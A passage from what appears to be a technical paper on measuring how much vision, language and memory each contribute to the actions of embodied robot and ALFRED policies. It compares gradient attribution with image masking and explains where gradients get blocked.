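Even in NEO-VLA, the gradient may not reach the inputs when the model runs on a robot. The model processes the images and the instruction once, stores the resulting keys and values, and reuses them in all ten denoising steps. This caching doesn't change the action, but if the software fills the cache without tracking gradients, the backward pass stops at the cached keys and values.

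The solution is to fill the cache again with gradient recording switched on. The gradients from the ten steps add up at the cache, so one backward pass through the backbone is enough. The extra resource needed is mostly memory, since the software has to keep the backbone's intermediate results. Yao and colleagues do something similar for navigation models, with a fully differentiable pass over the instruction and the images.

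Recurrent policies carry their context in a hidden state. At each step, Baseline combines the current image, the instruction and the previous action with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ from the step before:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}\big([v_t; \hat{x}_t; a_{t-1}],\, h_{t-1}\big)$$

If an agent passed a sink five steps ago and now turns back towards it, the frame with the sink can affect the turn only through the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. An attribution that treats $h_{t-1}$ as a constant misses that frame. The percentages that Jain and colleagues report for vision, language and the previous action have no entry for the hidden state, so they don't show how much a decision depends on memory.

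Keeping the derivatives for the whole episode would let the gradient reach the earlier frames, but when the agent acts on its own, the gradient still couldn't pass through its previous action. That action is chosen as the highest-scoring option from the step before, and the choice blocks the gradient. On the expert's path this doesn't matter, because the previous action comes from the demonstration.

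E.T. takes every earlier frame as input, which avoids the problem of a hidden state. During training, it predicts the actions for all steps of a demonstration in one pass, and Pashevich and colleagues block each step from using later frames. Anyone reusing this pass for attribution has to select one step's action as the target. Summing over all steps would mix the attributions for different actions and favour early frames, which can affect more of the actions.

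### Comparing policies that stop at different points

The table shows how far back the gradient of an action score can flow in each ALFRED policy after any saved features are reconnected.

| Policy | Image | Action scores available at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pixels | All |
| MOCA | Pixels | All |
| E.T. | Pixels | All |
| HiTUT | Labels and boxes of detected objects | Those on the current branch |

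A comparison of pixel maps would have to leave out HiTUT. A comparison of targets that use every action's logit would too, unless someone runs HiTUT's missing branches. The gradient of the chosen action's probability at the fusion layer is available for all four models. This is a practical reason to use Jain and colleagues' target and stopping point, separate from their claim that the chosen action best explains a decision.

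The features at the fusion layer don't represent the same thing in every policy. E.T. encodes words, images and actions separately before it combines them. MOCA processes its image features with filters computed from the instruction before fusion, so some of the instruction's influence is attributed to vision. In Baseline, the previous hidden state determines how much weight each word gets, so earlier images can affect the language features.

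Gradient times input also depends on where the backward pass stops. Suppose a policy's score is $v + l$, where the visual feature is $v = x^2$ for an image input $x$, and the language feature is $l = y$ for a word input $y$. With $x = y = 1$, both features have an attribution of 1 at the fusion layer, so vision and language get 50 per cent each. At the inputs, the image has an attribution of 2 and the word 1, so vision gets 67 per cent, although the policy and target are the same. If two policies do different amounts of processing before the fusion layer, a difference in their percentages may come from the stopping point.

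Changing the input avoids this problem. One can hide the same mug in the same frame for all four policies and measure how much the log-odds of the chosen action change. The effect passes through detectors, planners and caches even if they are not differentiable. For HiTUT, the probability would have to include the planner's choice, and the planner would have to run again on the changed image. Masking the image may disrupt a detector more or less than a ResNet.

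The main drawback of hiding parts of the image is the computation it takes. Dividing a 224 by 224 image into 16-pixel squares and hiding them one at a time takes 196 forward passes, or 9,800 for an episode of 50 steps. If a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, hiding squares takes roughly 65 times as much as a gradient. A navigation model that receives several earlier frames at every step needs even more, which is one reason Yao and colleagues chose a gradient method.
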